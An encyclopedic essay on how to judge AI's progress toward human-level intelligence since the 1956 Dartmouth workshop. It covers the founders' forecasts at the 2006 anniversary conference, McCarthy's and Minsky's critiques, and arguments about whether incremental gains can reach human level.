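# Progress toward human-level AI since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, and how to judge its pace

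## What the Dartmouth founders proposed and what counts as progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that would count as intelligent in a person. Most accounts date it to the summer of 1956, when a small group of mathematicians and engineers met at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, to work on the subject under that name. They hoped that a machine would eventually be able to do whatever a human mind can do. By 2006, when Dartmouth held a fiftieth-anniversary conference, nobody had built such a machine, and many researchers had grown impatient. In 2026 people complain more often that AI is moving too fast. People who make either complaint assume some standard for an adequate pace, and those who disagree about the pace are often, though not always, using different standards.

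### The 1955 proposal

In August 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth, asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to hold a two-month workshop for about ten people. He wrote the proposal with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) starts from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Someone would first work out exactly what a mental ability consists of, and a machine would then carry it out. The conjecture includes no date for achieving this.

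The proposal listed seven problems to work on:

1. Automatic computers. The authors granted that the machines of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the bigger obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".
2. Programming a computer to use a language. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules. To generalise, on this view, is to admit a new word together with rules for what sentences containing it imply. They conceded that nobody had worked out any examples.
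3. Neuron nets. How could one arrange a set of simulated neurons so that they form concepts?
4. The size of a calculation. If a machine can check any proposed answer to a problem, it can solve the problem by trying every answer in turn. This is inefficient, and to say how much better another method is, one needs a way to measure the complexity of a calculation.
5. Self-improvement. A truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and a few schemes for this already existed.
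6. Abstractions. How could a machine form them from sensory and other data?
7. Randomness and creativity. Perhaps creative thinking differs from merely competent thinking by a dose of randomness, with intuition to guide it.

The founders thought that a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a single summer. This claim was more modest than it sounds, since an advance on just one of the seven problems would have satisfied it. But the ambition behind it was large at a time when no computer had more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory for programs and data.

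The Foundation cautiously offered $7,500 for five weeks. Robert Morison, the officer in charge, called the grant "a modest gamble" in a letter held by the Rockefeller Archive Center. In *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, Grace Solomonoff reconstructed the summer from participants' notes. The workshop ran for about eight weeks, from roughly June 18 to August 17, and three to eight people attended a typical daily session. Only McCarthy, Minsky and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout.

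Fifty years later, in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy said the plan failed partly because of money, but mainly because the participants arrived with their own research agendas and mostly kept to them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came for only a few days, made the strongest impression with a program that proved theorems in logic. McCarthy had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI and did not get one. He thought the summer's main outcome was the idea of AI as a branch of science, which drew in people who then pursued it in their own ways. He told a symposium of the field's American association, AAAI (2006), that he had not expected the workshop's symbolic role to matter more than its results.

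### Seventy years in outline

The first programs played games, proved theorems and solved arithmetic problems typed in English. In his 2018 essay *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks explains that early computers had very few ways to sense the world or act on it, so researchers chose tasks that needed neither. Most of the funding came from the US military and went to a handful of laboratories, which left them vulnerable when sponsors lost patience. In 1966 a government panel issued a damning report on machine translation, and American funding for it dried up. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill advised the British research council against funding ambitious work on machine intelligence. Many histories call the following years the first "AI winter". *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in the field's main professional magazine, Communications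 of the ACM, disputes this using membership figures. The largest American interest group for AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, so funding cuts at a few famous laboratories are a poor guide to the size of the field.

The 1980s brought a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers have drawn from interviews with specialists. The boom ended as companies found that they had to hire new experts to keep the rules working, and at the end of 1987 the Pentagon's research agency abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column in Communications of the ACM, describes a two-decade slump that followed. By 2010, mentions of artificial intelligence in a large sample of English text had fallen to less than a third of their peak rate. Research continued, much of it under other names such as machine learning and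 pattern recognition. Researchers also moved from hand-written rules of logic towards probability and statistics, which, according to Communications of the ACM, had contributed nothing to the approaches that dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s.

Most of the progress after 2006 came from neural networks, webs of simulated neurons whose connections a program adjusts until the outputs are right. The method for adjusting them dates from the 1980s, when networks had two or three layers, and Brooks admits that he and his colleagues had dismissed it as a dead end. Far more computing power allowed networks with more layers, which brought AI back into public view in the 2010s. Researchers then developed language models, networks that learn to predict the next word of a text, and later agents, language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Dejan's *How did the 1955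 plan for AI go?* (2026) points out that nobody has written down what these networks learn as a precise description of the kind the 1955 conjecture called for, so their abilities have advanced faster than the theory. The same page quotes a figure from Anthropic relevant to the founders' fifth problem. In May 2026 the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its products, up from a few percent before February 2025.

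### Human-level, general and narrow

Human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly everything a person can do with their mind. Authors differ on whether physical work counts too, and the choice can shift a forecast by years. Narrow AI is a system for one kind of task, such as playing chess. McCarthy said in 2006 that chess programs "do not know that they are chess programs"; they represent only positions on a board. Superintelligence is AI well beyond the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

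Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody built it for. Many people use the term as a synonym for human-level AI. The science writer George Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that, in the lean years of the 1990s, the term was taken up by a small community of researchers who thought the field had lost sight of its original aim. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls that people took anyone who talked of real thinking machines for "a nutcase". In a 2018 essay, Brooks counted 47 papers in ten years of the community's journal, none of which described a working system that was intelligent in any meaningful way. He also objected that the name made an old goal look new, because AI researchers had wanted general intelligence all along. He was probably right about the goal, but his count of papers was less useful as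 a guide to where progress would come from. A reader replied under the essay that OpenAI, then a young research company, already described its mission as building safe AGI. By September 2026 OpenAI was suggesting that AGI had arrived or was imminent.

Generality and level of ability are separate dimensions, but Musser reports that people increasingly conflate them, so that "AGI" now often means something closer to superintelligence. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any human but can do nothing else, so its level is superhuman and its generality close to nil. The first large language models were barely articulate, but a user could ask them to attempt almost anything that words can express. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who makes this argument in Musser's article, concludes that AGI arrived with those models. Someone who expects AGI to match a skilled professional will find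 that absurd, though the two may agree about everything the models can do. Human-level AI requires both the range and the ability of a person. In the decades after Dartmouth, the best-known successes were mostly gains in level on narrow tasks, which is one reason people could see the same achievements as either great progress or almost none.

Progress is also hard to score because of what researchers call the AI effect. Once a machine can do a task, people stop counting the task as a sign of intelligence. Musser describes the field redrawing the line between human and machine after chess, after the board game Go and again after chatbots. If every success drops off the list, progress will look slow however fast it is. But redrawing the line is sometimes fair. People had supposed that good chess required general intelligence, and chess programs showed that it doesn't. The opposite bias also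 exists. Musser observes that the leading companies now try to erase the distinction between human and machine that earlier researchers kept restoring.

### Five yardsticks

The most obvious way to judge the pace is to compare it with what the field promised, but the result depends on which promise one picks. In 1955 the Dartmouth founders proposed only to make a significant advance on at least one problem. Five years later Simon declared that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. The field could miss Simon's deadline by decades and still achieve what the founders proposed.

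A second way to judge progress is by the distance that remains. People usually mean this when they call progress slow, but it is by far the hardest measure to apply because it requires knowing how to get there. In 2006 McCarthy wrote that AI had "advanced enormously" but still needed new ideas, and that nobody had a well-accepted, plausible plan for reaching human level. Without such a plan, even an expert's estimate of the remaining distance is close to a guess. In 2018, for example, Brooks told journalists that the field was not at any sudden inflection point, but eight years later a language model was writing most of a leading company's code.

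Progress can also be judged against the effort put in. Slow progress by a few dozen people on a small grant would not reflect badly on the field. Brooks recounts that Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, estimated in 1950 that sixty programmers could do the job in fifty years, or 3,000 person-years. Brooks estimates that researchers put in at least a million person-years between 1956 and 2018, more than 300 times as much. That could mean that the field wasted its effort or that Turing badly underestimated the task. The ratio alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but Brooks thinks the task is simply very hard.

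How fast AI seems to have progressed also depends on which field it is compared with. Replying to a reader of his essay, Brooks compared AI with chemistry. People tried for thousands of years to turn lead into gold, and Dmitri Mendeleev's early periodic table of 1869 probably made them feel suddenly much closer. Seventy years is short by comparison. Comparing AI with other computing fields is less flattering to the founders. Communications of the ACM points out that forecasters of the same era were also too optimistic about computer graphics, scientific computing and databases, but those fields eventually surpassed the forecasts, while the methods of early AI never delivered what Simon had promised.

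The last yardstick is what people need from the result. It is the only one of the five by which progress can be too fast as well as too slow, because capable machines may arrive before anyone has worked out how to use them safely or who answers for their mistakes. Dartmouth's seventieth-anniversary conference in October 2026, *What Must Remain Human?*, moved towards this question, shifting its focus from what AI can do to what people must do in its presence, including who is accountable when AI fails.

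XCON, an expert system from the 1980s boom, did well by one of these measures and badly by another. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for the computer maker DEC to turn customers' requirements into exact factory specifications. The first version had 480 rules. According to Communications of the ACM, it cut months from delivery times, and DEC estimated that XCON and one related system saved it over $40 million a year. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, but they would have cancelled out savings of that size only if each had cost nearly $700,000 a year. If DEC's figure is even roughly right, XCON gave the company something it badly needed. It hardly counts as a step towards human-level AI, because all its rules were about configuring one company's computers. To teach such a system a second job, engineers had to interview new experts and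 write new rules.

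## What leading researchers said of the first fifty years

By the 2000s the founders of AI thought the whole field shared XCON's narrowness. They had wanted one machine with general intelligence, but the field had produced a great many programs that each did one thing. Other researchers considered the same programs evidence of a thriving science.

### The anniversary conference

Dartmouth's fiftieth-anniversary conference, AI@50, took place on July 13–15, 2006. Five people from the original workshop came: McCarthy, Minsky, Solomonoff, Oliver Selfridge and Trenchard More. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave a $200,000 grant and wanted a report in return, partly to assess whether the problems of 1955 had turned out easier or harder than people first thought.

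The speakers had many achievements to report. The roboticist Daniela Rus pointed out that in 1956 there were no robots in the modern sense, only fixed machines for specific jobs. By 2006 robots vacuumed homes and travelled across Mars, and one had won a 132-mile race through the Mojave Desert. But the field still had no general theory of intelligence or of learning, and the speakers disagreed about how to proceed without one.

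The researchers disagreed most about logic and probability. A logical program derives conclusions from facts and rules that people write down, while a probabilistic program estimates from data how likely each answer is. McCarthy still favoured logic. So did Ronald Brachman, who said that the 1955 proposal's idea of thought as the manipulation of words by rules had served as a common basis for much of the work since. The mathematician David Mumford called logic brittle and thought that probabilistic methods had been gradually displacing it for fifty years. Eugene Charniak, who worked on language, said that "statistics has taken over natural language processing because it works."

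People who preferred logic also tended to think AI should learn from human psychology. Pat Langley argued that the field would reach human level only if it went back to studying how people think, as Newell and Simon had done. Peter Norvig of Google was content with whatever worked. He said his colleagues could translate between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy using statistics, though nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic.

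Neural networks had a modest place in the programme. Simon Osindero discussed more powerful networks he was developing with Geoffrey Hinton. Minsky recalled that he had given up his early work on networks around 1956 because other uses of computers looked more promising. Nils Nilsson of Stanford took the disagreements calmly and said that there were many routes to the summit.

### Forecasts for 2056

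The five founders gave very different answers when asked what AI would be like in another fifty years. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. Selfridge expected that by then computers would do more planning and incorporate feelings, but would remain below human level. Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination, and hoped that people would always control them. Solomonoff said that really smart machines were not far off. He saw the danger as political, because individuals and governments can misuse the great power that computing gives them. Minsky said progress would require a few bright researchers to pursue their own good ideas instead of their advisers'. He complained that too many students were going into business or law.

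These men had been present at the start and had followed the field for fifty years, yet their answers ranged from fairly soon to probably never. That experience evidently wasn't enough for them to judge how much further there was to go.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the boldest forecast. He said that people could be confident of a machine capable of passing the Turing test within a quarter of a century, which means by 2031. In this test a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil gave the talk again a day later at a symposium, and the notes that AAAI published record his reasoning:

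1. The power of information technology doubles every year. People underestimate where this leads because a straight line approximates an exponential curve only over a short stretch. Twenty-five doublings multiply the starting figure by about 34 million.
2. The resolution of brain scans also doubles every year, so researchers will be able to see how the brain works and copy its methods.
3. Those methods should be simple enough to copy. The human genome, which contains the design of the brain, comes to only 30–100 million bytes when compressed.

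Critics objected that exponential growth always stops, as it did for the rabbits that overran Australia. Kurzweil granted that there were limits but thought them too distant to matter much, because a new technology could take over when an old one reached its limits. This answers the objection about growth in computing power, but it does less to show that more computing power will produce more intelligence. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) had already asked whether AI has an equivalent of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and answered only "No."

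Someone at the conference took an informal poll of seven questions, and AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* preserves the result of one of them. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% answered "More than 50 years" and another 41% answered "Never". At most 18% chose an earlier date, so McCarthy, with his "likely" by 2056, was among the optimists.

The poll is weak evidence, though. Nobody knows how many people answered it. Luke Muehlhauser, who has studied forecasts of AI, points out that many respondents were probably students, and DARPA did pay for several dozen graduate students and postdocs to attend. He adds that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. Someone who expected machines to match every human skill without becoming conscious could therefore have answered "Never". The poll suggests that few people in the room expected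 success soon, but it doesn't show what experts believed in 2006.

### McCarthy's diagnosis

McCarthy gave the most detailed explanation of why the goal was still so distant in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007. He found the slow progress unsurprising because the problem is hard, and he acknowledged that there had been important progress. But it bothered him that many researchers, under pressure to exploit what they had already discovered, had responded to the slowness by redefining AI so that people kept the hardest part of the work.

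McCarthy had already made this complaint in 1998, when he opened a lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, with nearly the same sentences. By 2007 he had thought for about a decade that the field was avoiding the main problem, so he was not reacting to a disappointment of the 2000s.

McCarthy considered deciding what matters the hardest part of the work. When engineers write an ordinary program, they decide beforehand what it will take into account. McCarthy called this a bounded informatic situation, meaning that the kinds of information and reasoning available to the program are fixed in advance. *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (McCarthy, 2006) gives two well-known systems as examples. In the "blocks world", a toy problem that many researchers studied, a program can record that one block is on another, but not that it is only partly on it. MYCIN, a medical expert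 system of the 1970s, had entries for diseases, symptoms and drugs, but none for individual patients or events in time, so a doctor could not tell it that the previous patient with the same symptoms had died.

People live in what McCarthy called the common-sense informatic situation. They know only some of the facts, many of their concepts have no exact definition, and there is no limit set in advance on what might turn out to be relevant. His favourite example came from an article on how to grade a physics exam. The question asks students to find the height of a building with a barometer. They are supposed to read the air pressure at the bottom and at the top, and use

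height = difference in mercury level × (density of mercury ÷ density of air).

Mercury is roughly 11,000 times as dense as air near the ground, so a difference of 4.5 millimetres means a building about 50 metres tall. A program that contains this formula needs only the two readings. But a student can also find the height in other ways:

- Drop the barometer from the roof and time the fall. An object falls ½gt² metres in t seconds, where g is about 9.8, so a fall of 3.2 seconds also gives about 50 metres.
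- Measure the barometer and its shadow, then the building's shadow, and work out the height by proportion.
- Lower the barometer to the ground on a string and measure the string.
- Climb down the building on a rope, using the barometer as a ruler.
- Ignore the barometer, count the storeys and multiply by ten feet.
- Offer the barometer to the janitor in exchange for the answer.

To grade these answers, a machine would need to know about falling objects, shadows and string, and that janitors tend to know their buildings and might like a barometer. Its designers could not list all this beforehand, because the next student may think of a different answer. Even the formula for falling objects is useless to anyone who doesn't know that people can drop things from the roofs of buildings.

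Most students give the expected answer because they first narrow the problem. They notice that they are in a physics exam and assume that the barometer is there to measure air pressure. Logicians call this kind of inference nonmonotonic, meaning that a new fact can overturn the conclusion. If you hear that an animal is a bird, you conclude that it can fly, but you withdraw that conclusion when you learn that it is a penguin. In ordinary mathematical logic, extra premises never remove a conclusion. McCarthy had helped to invent extensions of logic that allow this, but he admitted in October 2006 that nobody had discovered a sufficiently general way to do it.

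The step is also risky. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that the planet was at most 40 million years old. His arithmetic was correct, but he assumed he knew of every important source of heat, and nobody had yet discovered radioactivity.

A human-level machine would also have to take in new facts without starting over, an ability McCarthy called elaboration tolerance. Engineers could add a concept that MYCIN lacked, but nobody can redesign a person from the outside, so people have to add new concepts themselves. McCarthy's list of unsolved problems also included introspection, reasoning about actions, and handling the context in which a statement holds. He thought the widest gap between people and computers was in heuristics, the rules of thumb for where to look for a solution, and that the speed of computers hid this gap. He expected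 any approach, including neural networks, to face these problems.

He was sharply critical of applied work. In the 2004 slides he dated AI as "an industrial technology with limited goals" to the 1970s. He doubted that much of the research aimed at a quick payoff was on any path to human-level AI, and added that the researchers didn't claim it was. In 2006 he said he was dissatisfied with most of his colleagues' lack of ambition. He thought the programs in DARPA's race for driverless vehicles were narrow in the same way as chess programs. None of them represented the other competitors, and the referees paused vehicles so that they would never come within sight of one another.

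Yet McCarthy never doubted that human-level AI would come. In 2004 he wrote of the date, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years". That range is nearly impossible to refute, but it follows from his diagnosis: if the field lacks fundamental ideas, nobody can schedule when someone will have them. He asked whether another factor of 1,000 in computer speed, more hand-written facts, or bigger neural networks would be enough, and again answered "No."

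### Was the field "brain-dead"?

Minsky made a similar charge more rudely. In a speech at Boston University, he declared that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s" (Mark Baard, *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research*, Wired News, May 2003). He said expert systems had reached a dead end. They could not learn things that most three-year-olds know, and engineers had to start over for each new kind of problem because the systems never accumulated common sense. He thought that only one researcher had committed himself to solving this: Douglas Lenat, whose project Cyc contained more than a million rules entered by hand, including the fact that people stop buying things once they die. Minsky was harshest about "these stupid little robots", which he said graduate students were wasting three years of their lives soldering and repairing.

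Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, called the remarks "surprising and disappointing". He said the previous fifteen years had been very exciting and research on learning, vision, robotics and reasoning had made tremendous progress. Tom Mitchell, then president of AAAI, pointed to systems that find subtle patterns in huge amounts of data. Brooks ran the laboratory Minsky had co-founded and suspected that he was the target. He replied that robotics was driving advances in vision, and that much of human intelligence is not under conscious control. Martha Pollack of the University of Michigan blamed the AI effect, in which people come to see every solved problem as "just another computer system".

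Minsky was complaining that almost nobody was working on general intelligence, and his critics answered mostly with progress on particular abilities, which doesn't really contradict him. Mitchell came closest to addressing the complaint when he asked which research strategy would lead from those abilities to "an integrated, autonomous intelligent agent". Neither side had evidence about that, so they could agree on nearly every fact about the programs of 2003 and still disagree about whether the field was doing well.

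Jim Davies shared this impatience. In *AI is not brain dead, but perhaps it's mentally handicapped* (2005), he called Minsky his hero and complained that Minsky had slammed everyone in the field, but largely agreed with him. Davies had grown dissatisfied with his colleagues' work for the same reason, and he referred to the attempt to build human-level intelligence as "the Great Work". The trade magazine Dr. Dobb's was more positive in *AI* (2007), which teased the field for a "seemingly genetic propensity to overpromise" but credited it with significant advances on all the problems that the Dartmouth proposal had targeted. The field had clearly kept the founders' most modest promise, though it took longer than the summer they had planned.

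Part of the impatience came from the way researchers made their careers. In Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, Minsky accused them of "physics envy", a wish to reduce the brain to simple formulas, and of retreating into ever smaller specialties. At AI@50 he also said that too many of them worked on whatever was popular and published only their successes, and that AI could not become a science until it published its failures too. A student who improved a speech recogniser by a few percent could publish the result, while one who spent five years failing to give a machine common sense might have nothing to publish.

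The founders also had something at stake. Minsky and McCarthy had both spent decades on common-sense reasoning, McCarthy with a logic-based approach that fewer and fewer people used. When they said the field was neglecting the central problem, they were also saying it was neglecting their work. Their alarm is therefore poor evidence of how slow progress was, though they may still have been right. Russell, too, had reasons to defend the methods in his textbook.

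The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2007), in *Level-headed*, doubted that human-level intelligence is a well-defined goal. He argued that as researchers learn more about thinking and computation, both the mileposts and people's regard for past achievements will keep shifting in unpredictable ways. The essay directly followed McCarthy's in the same journal issue. The Dutch national library's contents list and the computer-science index dblp name McDermott as its only author. Another index also credits Charniak, probably by mistake, since the abstract is in the first person singular.

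McDermott granted that it would be fun to have a computer that solved brain teasers as well as the average scientist. But he thought concentrating on them was parochial because it overlooked the role of language in everything people do, a role that hardly anyone understood in computational terms. This criticism clearly applied to McCarthy, who used puzzles such as the barometer problem and missionaries and cannibals. If McDermott was right, the field had no fixed endpoint, so nobody could say what fraction of the way it had come. People could still compare what machines did in one year with what they did in another.

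### The verdicts in December 2026

Twenty of the fifty years to 2056 have passed. Language models now hold conversations on almost any subject and prove theorems that mathematicians had spent decades trying to prove. People still argue about whether this amounts to human-level AI, but the pessimists of 2006 have clearly done worse than the optimists. Of the founders' forecasts, Solomonoff's remark that really smart machines were not far off has held up best, though it was hard to get wrong because he named no date and didn't define "really smart". McCarthy's "likely but not assured" now looks too cautious. Selfridge's forecast that machines would stay below human level until 2056 could still prove right, but few people would bet on it today. If finding a proof takes imagination, the new proofs also count against More's view.

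Kurzweil's 2031 forecast, which many at AI@50 disputed, now looks about right, or even late, depending on how strict the test is. His essay about a public bet on the question, *Why I Think I Will Win*, set a high bar by requiring the machine to communicate by text at least as competently as a person on any subject within human experience. Only some of his reasons have held up as well as his date. Computing power did grow enormously and mattered a great deal, but brain scans, which he expected to supply the methods, contributed very little to language models.

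The advocates of statistics and learning won the argument over method. Norvig's translation program anticipated language models on a small scale by learning from large amounts of text instead of relying on an expert's rules. Langley's view that AI had to return to psychology has found no support so far. Minsky was right that expert systems were a dead end but wrong to call the field brain-dead, because the technique for training neural networks already existed at the time and Hinton's group was improving it. Cyc, the project Minsky singled out for praise, did not lead to general intelligence.

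McCarthy's claims are harder to judge. He said that bigger neural networks would not be enough, and much of the later progress came from making them bigger. But researchers also changed the networks' design and training, so one can still argue that the breakthrough needed new ideas, as he had said. He was right that the programs of 2006 broke down outside the situations their designers had foreseen, and today's models are useful largely because they don't break down so easily. A user can tell one that the previous patient died, and it will take that into account without an engineer's help. It can also grade the barometer answers, although that test is now worthless because the story is widely available online. A fair test would need a new problem with equally odd solutions.

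McCarthy was mistaken about whether programs would need common sense before they could learn from the web. In 2006 he wrote that no amount of computing power would give human-level intelligence without common sense, and that researchers did not yet understand how to provide it. He cited Lenat's view that programs would reach a key level when they could learn from the World Wide Web, and agreed with Lenat that they first needed more common-sense knowledge. Language models instead acquired much of their common sense by training on text from the web. McCarthy had allowed for something like this in 2004, when he remarked in passing that a learning system might reach human-level performance "without the understanding", which was probably his best prediction.

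The researchers of 2006 generally gave accurate accounts of what the programs of their day could not do and why their colleagues avoided the general problem, because they could observe both directly. They generally did badly at predicting how long the remaining work would take and which method would succeed, because they had nothing to observe and tended to expect their own approach to succeed. Judging how far the field had come by 2006 therefore requires evidence beyond the founders' impatience or Russell's excitement.

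McDermott's prediction about mileposts has come true, to judge by the current disputes over whether AGI has arrived. He was also right about the importance of language, since language models gave machines their range of abilities. But he complained that people hardly understood the role of language in computational terms, and that is still largely true. McCarthy would have minded this too, because he wanted both machines that could reason about the everyday world and an understanding of how such reasoning works. He was too cautious about how quickly machines would become capable, but people still lack most of the understanding he hoped for.

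## Whether small steps can add up to human-level intelligence

McCarthy believed that somebody would have to understand common-sense reasoning before a machine could do it. Many of his colleagues thought that researchers would eventually reach human-level intelligence by making machines a little better at one thing after another, with or without a theory. By 2006, the two sides were still relying on general arguments that were more than forty years old.

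### The incremental argument

In a 1963 anthology of early AI papers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman granted that existing programs were at the low end of a continuum of intelligence. But they saw no reason to think that machines would never reach the human level, because nobody had produced any evidence, argument or theorem showing "an insurmountable hurdle along the continuum". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) quoted the passage in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* to attack it. He also quoted a more careful version by Paul Armer, who allowed that machines might have some upper limit but saw no evidence that existing machines were close to it.

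With its assumptions written out, the argument runs:

1. Human minds are physical systems, so human-level intelligence is physically possible.
2. Human intelligence consists of component abilities, such as seeing, using language, planning and learning, and machines improve at each of them when researchers work on it.
3. Nobody has shown that any of these abilities is closed to machines.
4. So if researchers keep working, machines will eventually reach human level.

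Few people in this dispute deny the first premise. Dreyfus (1992) wrote in *What Computers Still Can't Do* that fifty years of effort had failed to produce general intelligence from rules and facts, but even he added that the failure did not prove it impossible.

The first premise also leads defenders of the argument to think they don't need a theory of intelligence beyond the human. People already exist, so researchers can copy them. Newell and Simon tried to do this by recording what people said as they solved problems, then writing programs that took the same steps. Researchers can also train a machine on what people have written or on games they have played, and can give a person and a machine the same task to see which does better. Someone who set out to build a mind far above any human one would have no example to study and might not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. The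 field had never had an agreed theory anyway. Moor (2006) points out in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* that the field was launched by a shared vision of machines doing intelligent tasks, with no agreement on method or on which problems to choose.

Minsky thought the same approach would also explain genius. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, he doubted that ordinary thought and highly creative thought differ much, and he advised people to work out how anyone does ordinary things before trying to explain Beethoven. If he was right, a machine with ordinary human abilities would already have most of what it needs for extraordinary ones.

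The third premise is much weaker than the first. Dreyfus rewrote Feigenbaum and Feldman's passage as the work of a fifteenth-century alchemist, who concedes that his transformations of base metals are still at a low level but sees no proof that he will never find the philosopher's stone. Every sentence carries over, even though the alchemist was wasting his time. The lack of a known obstacle gives little reassurance when nobody understands the subject well enough to recognise one. But the parody doesn't weaken the first premise, because everyone has seen infants grow into adults who can think, whereas no alchemist had ever seen lead turn into gold.

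### How steady progress can stop short

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Suppose that human level is 100 points on some scale and that machines start at zero. Researchers add 10 points in the first year, and each year after that they add half as many as the year before. After n years the total is 20 × (1 − ½ⁿ), which is always below 20, so machines improve every year but never reach human level.

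Suppose instead that each year's gain is 10 divided by the number of the year: 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5, 2 and so on. These gains also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes any level, however high.

| Year | Total if gains halve | Total if the gain is 10 ÷ year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 29.3 |

In both columns, machines improve every year and nobody runs into a hurdle. The records are identical after two years, so they can't show which column leads to the goal. Continued improvement therefore doesn't guarantee that machines will reach it. A yearly gain that never fell below one point, for example, would be enough, since machines would then reach 100 within a century. Nobody in 2006 could have shown that progress met a condition like this, if only because there was no agreed scale for measuring it.

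The right-hand column reaches 100 in year 12,367. The conclusion of the incremental argument would then be true but of no practical interest, because "eventually" doesn't specify a date. Goertzel (2007) remarked that what will happen is much easier to predict than when, and that Microsoft could not even say how long its next version of Windows would take. A new Windows is a modest extension of software the company has built many times.

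Dreyfus thought he saw a stall of this kind in chess. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board. He wrote that nine years later the only improvement seemed to be that machines played poorly on a full-size board.

### Evolution and the steam engine

Defenders of the argument can point to evolution, which produced human beings through small steps. No theory guided it, and each change had to be small enough for the animal to survive. Open Philanthropy (2016) reproduces a hopeful passage on this theme by the statistician I. J. Good. He wrote that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were in human form. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, and one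 with that of a baby Newton only a small percentage more.

Evolution shows that a sequence of small steps from very simple creatures to people exists. It doesn't show that such a sequence is easy to find, since evolution worked on an immense number of organisms at once, and almost none of its lines of descent led to human intelligence. We can't infer much from the one line that did, because people could only ask the question on a planet where evolution had succeeded. The time evolution spent on a stage may also be a bad guide to how hard that stage is to engineer. Lizards evolved long before people who could play draughts, but programs played good draughts decades before robots could scramble over rough ground.

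The steam engine is a better comparison, because people built it. Thomas Newcomen built an engine that was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt later greatly reduced the coal it needed. Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first general theory of what such engines can do until 1824. Minsky defended a similar order for AI, with building before theory. In a passage from Dreyfus quoted in The New York Review of Books, he said that researchers might need experience with working intelligent systems, ad hoc ones if necessary, before they could design more economical ones.

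Carnot's theory also revealed a ceiling that the engine builders had been working under. In its modern form, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C (373 kelvins) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 kelvins), this comes to about 19%. An engineer who made better and better valves and pistons for such an engine would improve it every year and never pass 19%, much like the left-hand column of the table. Steam at 200 °C raises the limit to about 36%. Yet Richard Trevithick was already building engines with hotter, high-pressure steam around 1800, so builders sometimes got past a ceiling before anyone had explained that it was there.

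The comparison with Newcomen's engine fails in one important respect, because the early AI programs did only a small part of what human-level intelligence requires, and nobody knew how large a part. The engine could do its whole job from the start, though wastefully, and anyone could measure how much water it lifted per bushel of coal.

### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist who organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952, had seen early progress mislead researchers in that field. He later reported that they had solved many problems readily in their first year and came to feel that a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard. According to Dreyfus, five American agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation research over ten years.

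When people see a computer do something badly that no computer could do before, they assume that it needs only technical refinement to do it well. Bar-Hillel called this mistake the fallacy of the first step. In his experience, going from not doing a thing to doing it badly is usually a much smaller step than going from there to doing it well.

Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) recounts how Bar-Hillel tested this in person. He planned to argue at a 1967 symposium that a program which plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well may still be unable to play the rest. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert of MIT announced that a program by Richard Greenblatt had reached the level of a talented player with two years' experience. Bar-Hillel publicly admitted his mistake, then went to MIT to play the program himself. It answered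 within about a second, always by the book, until he played a tenth move that no expert would recommend. The program then took a minute and a half and made a terrible blunder.

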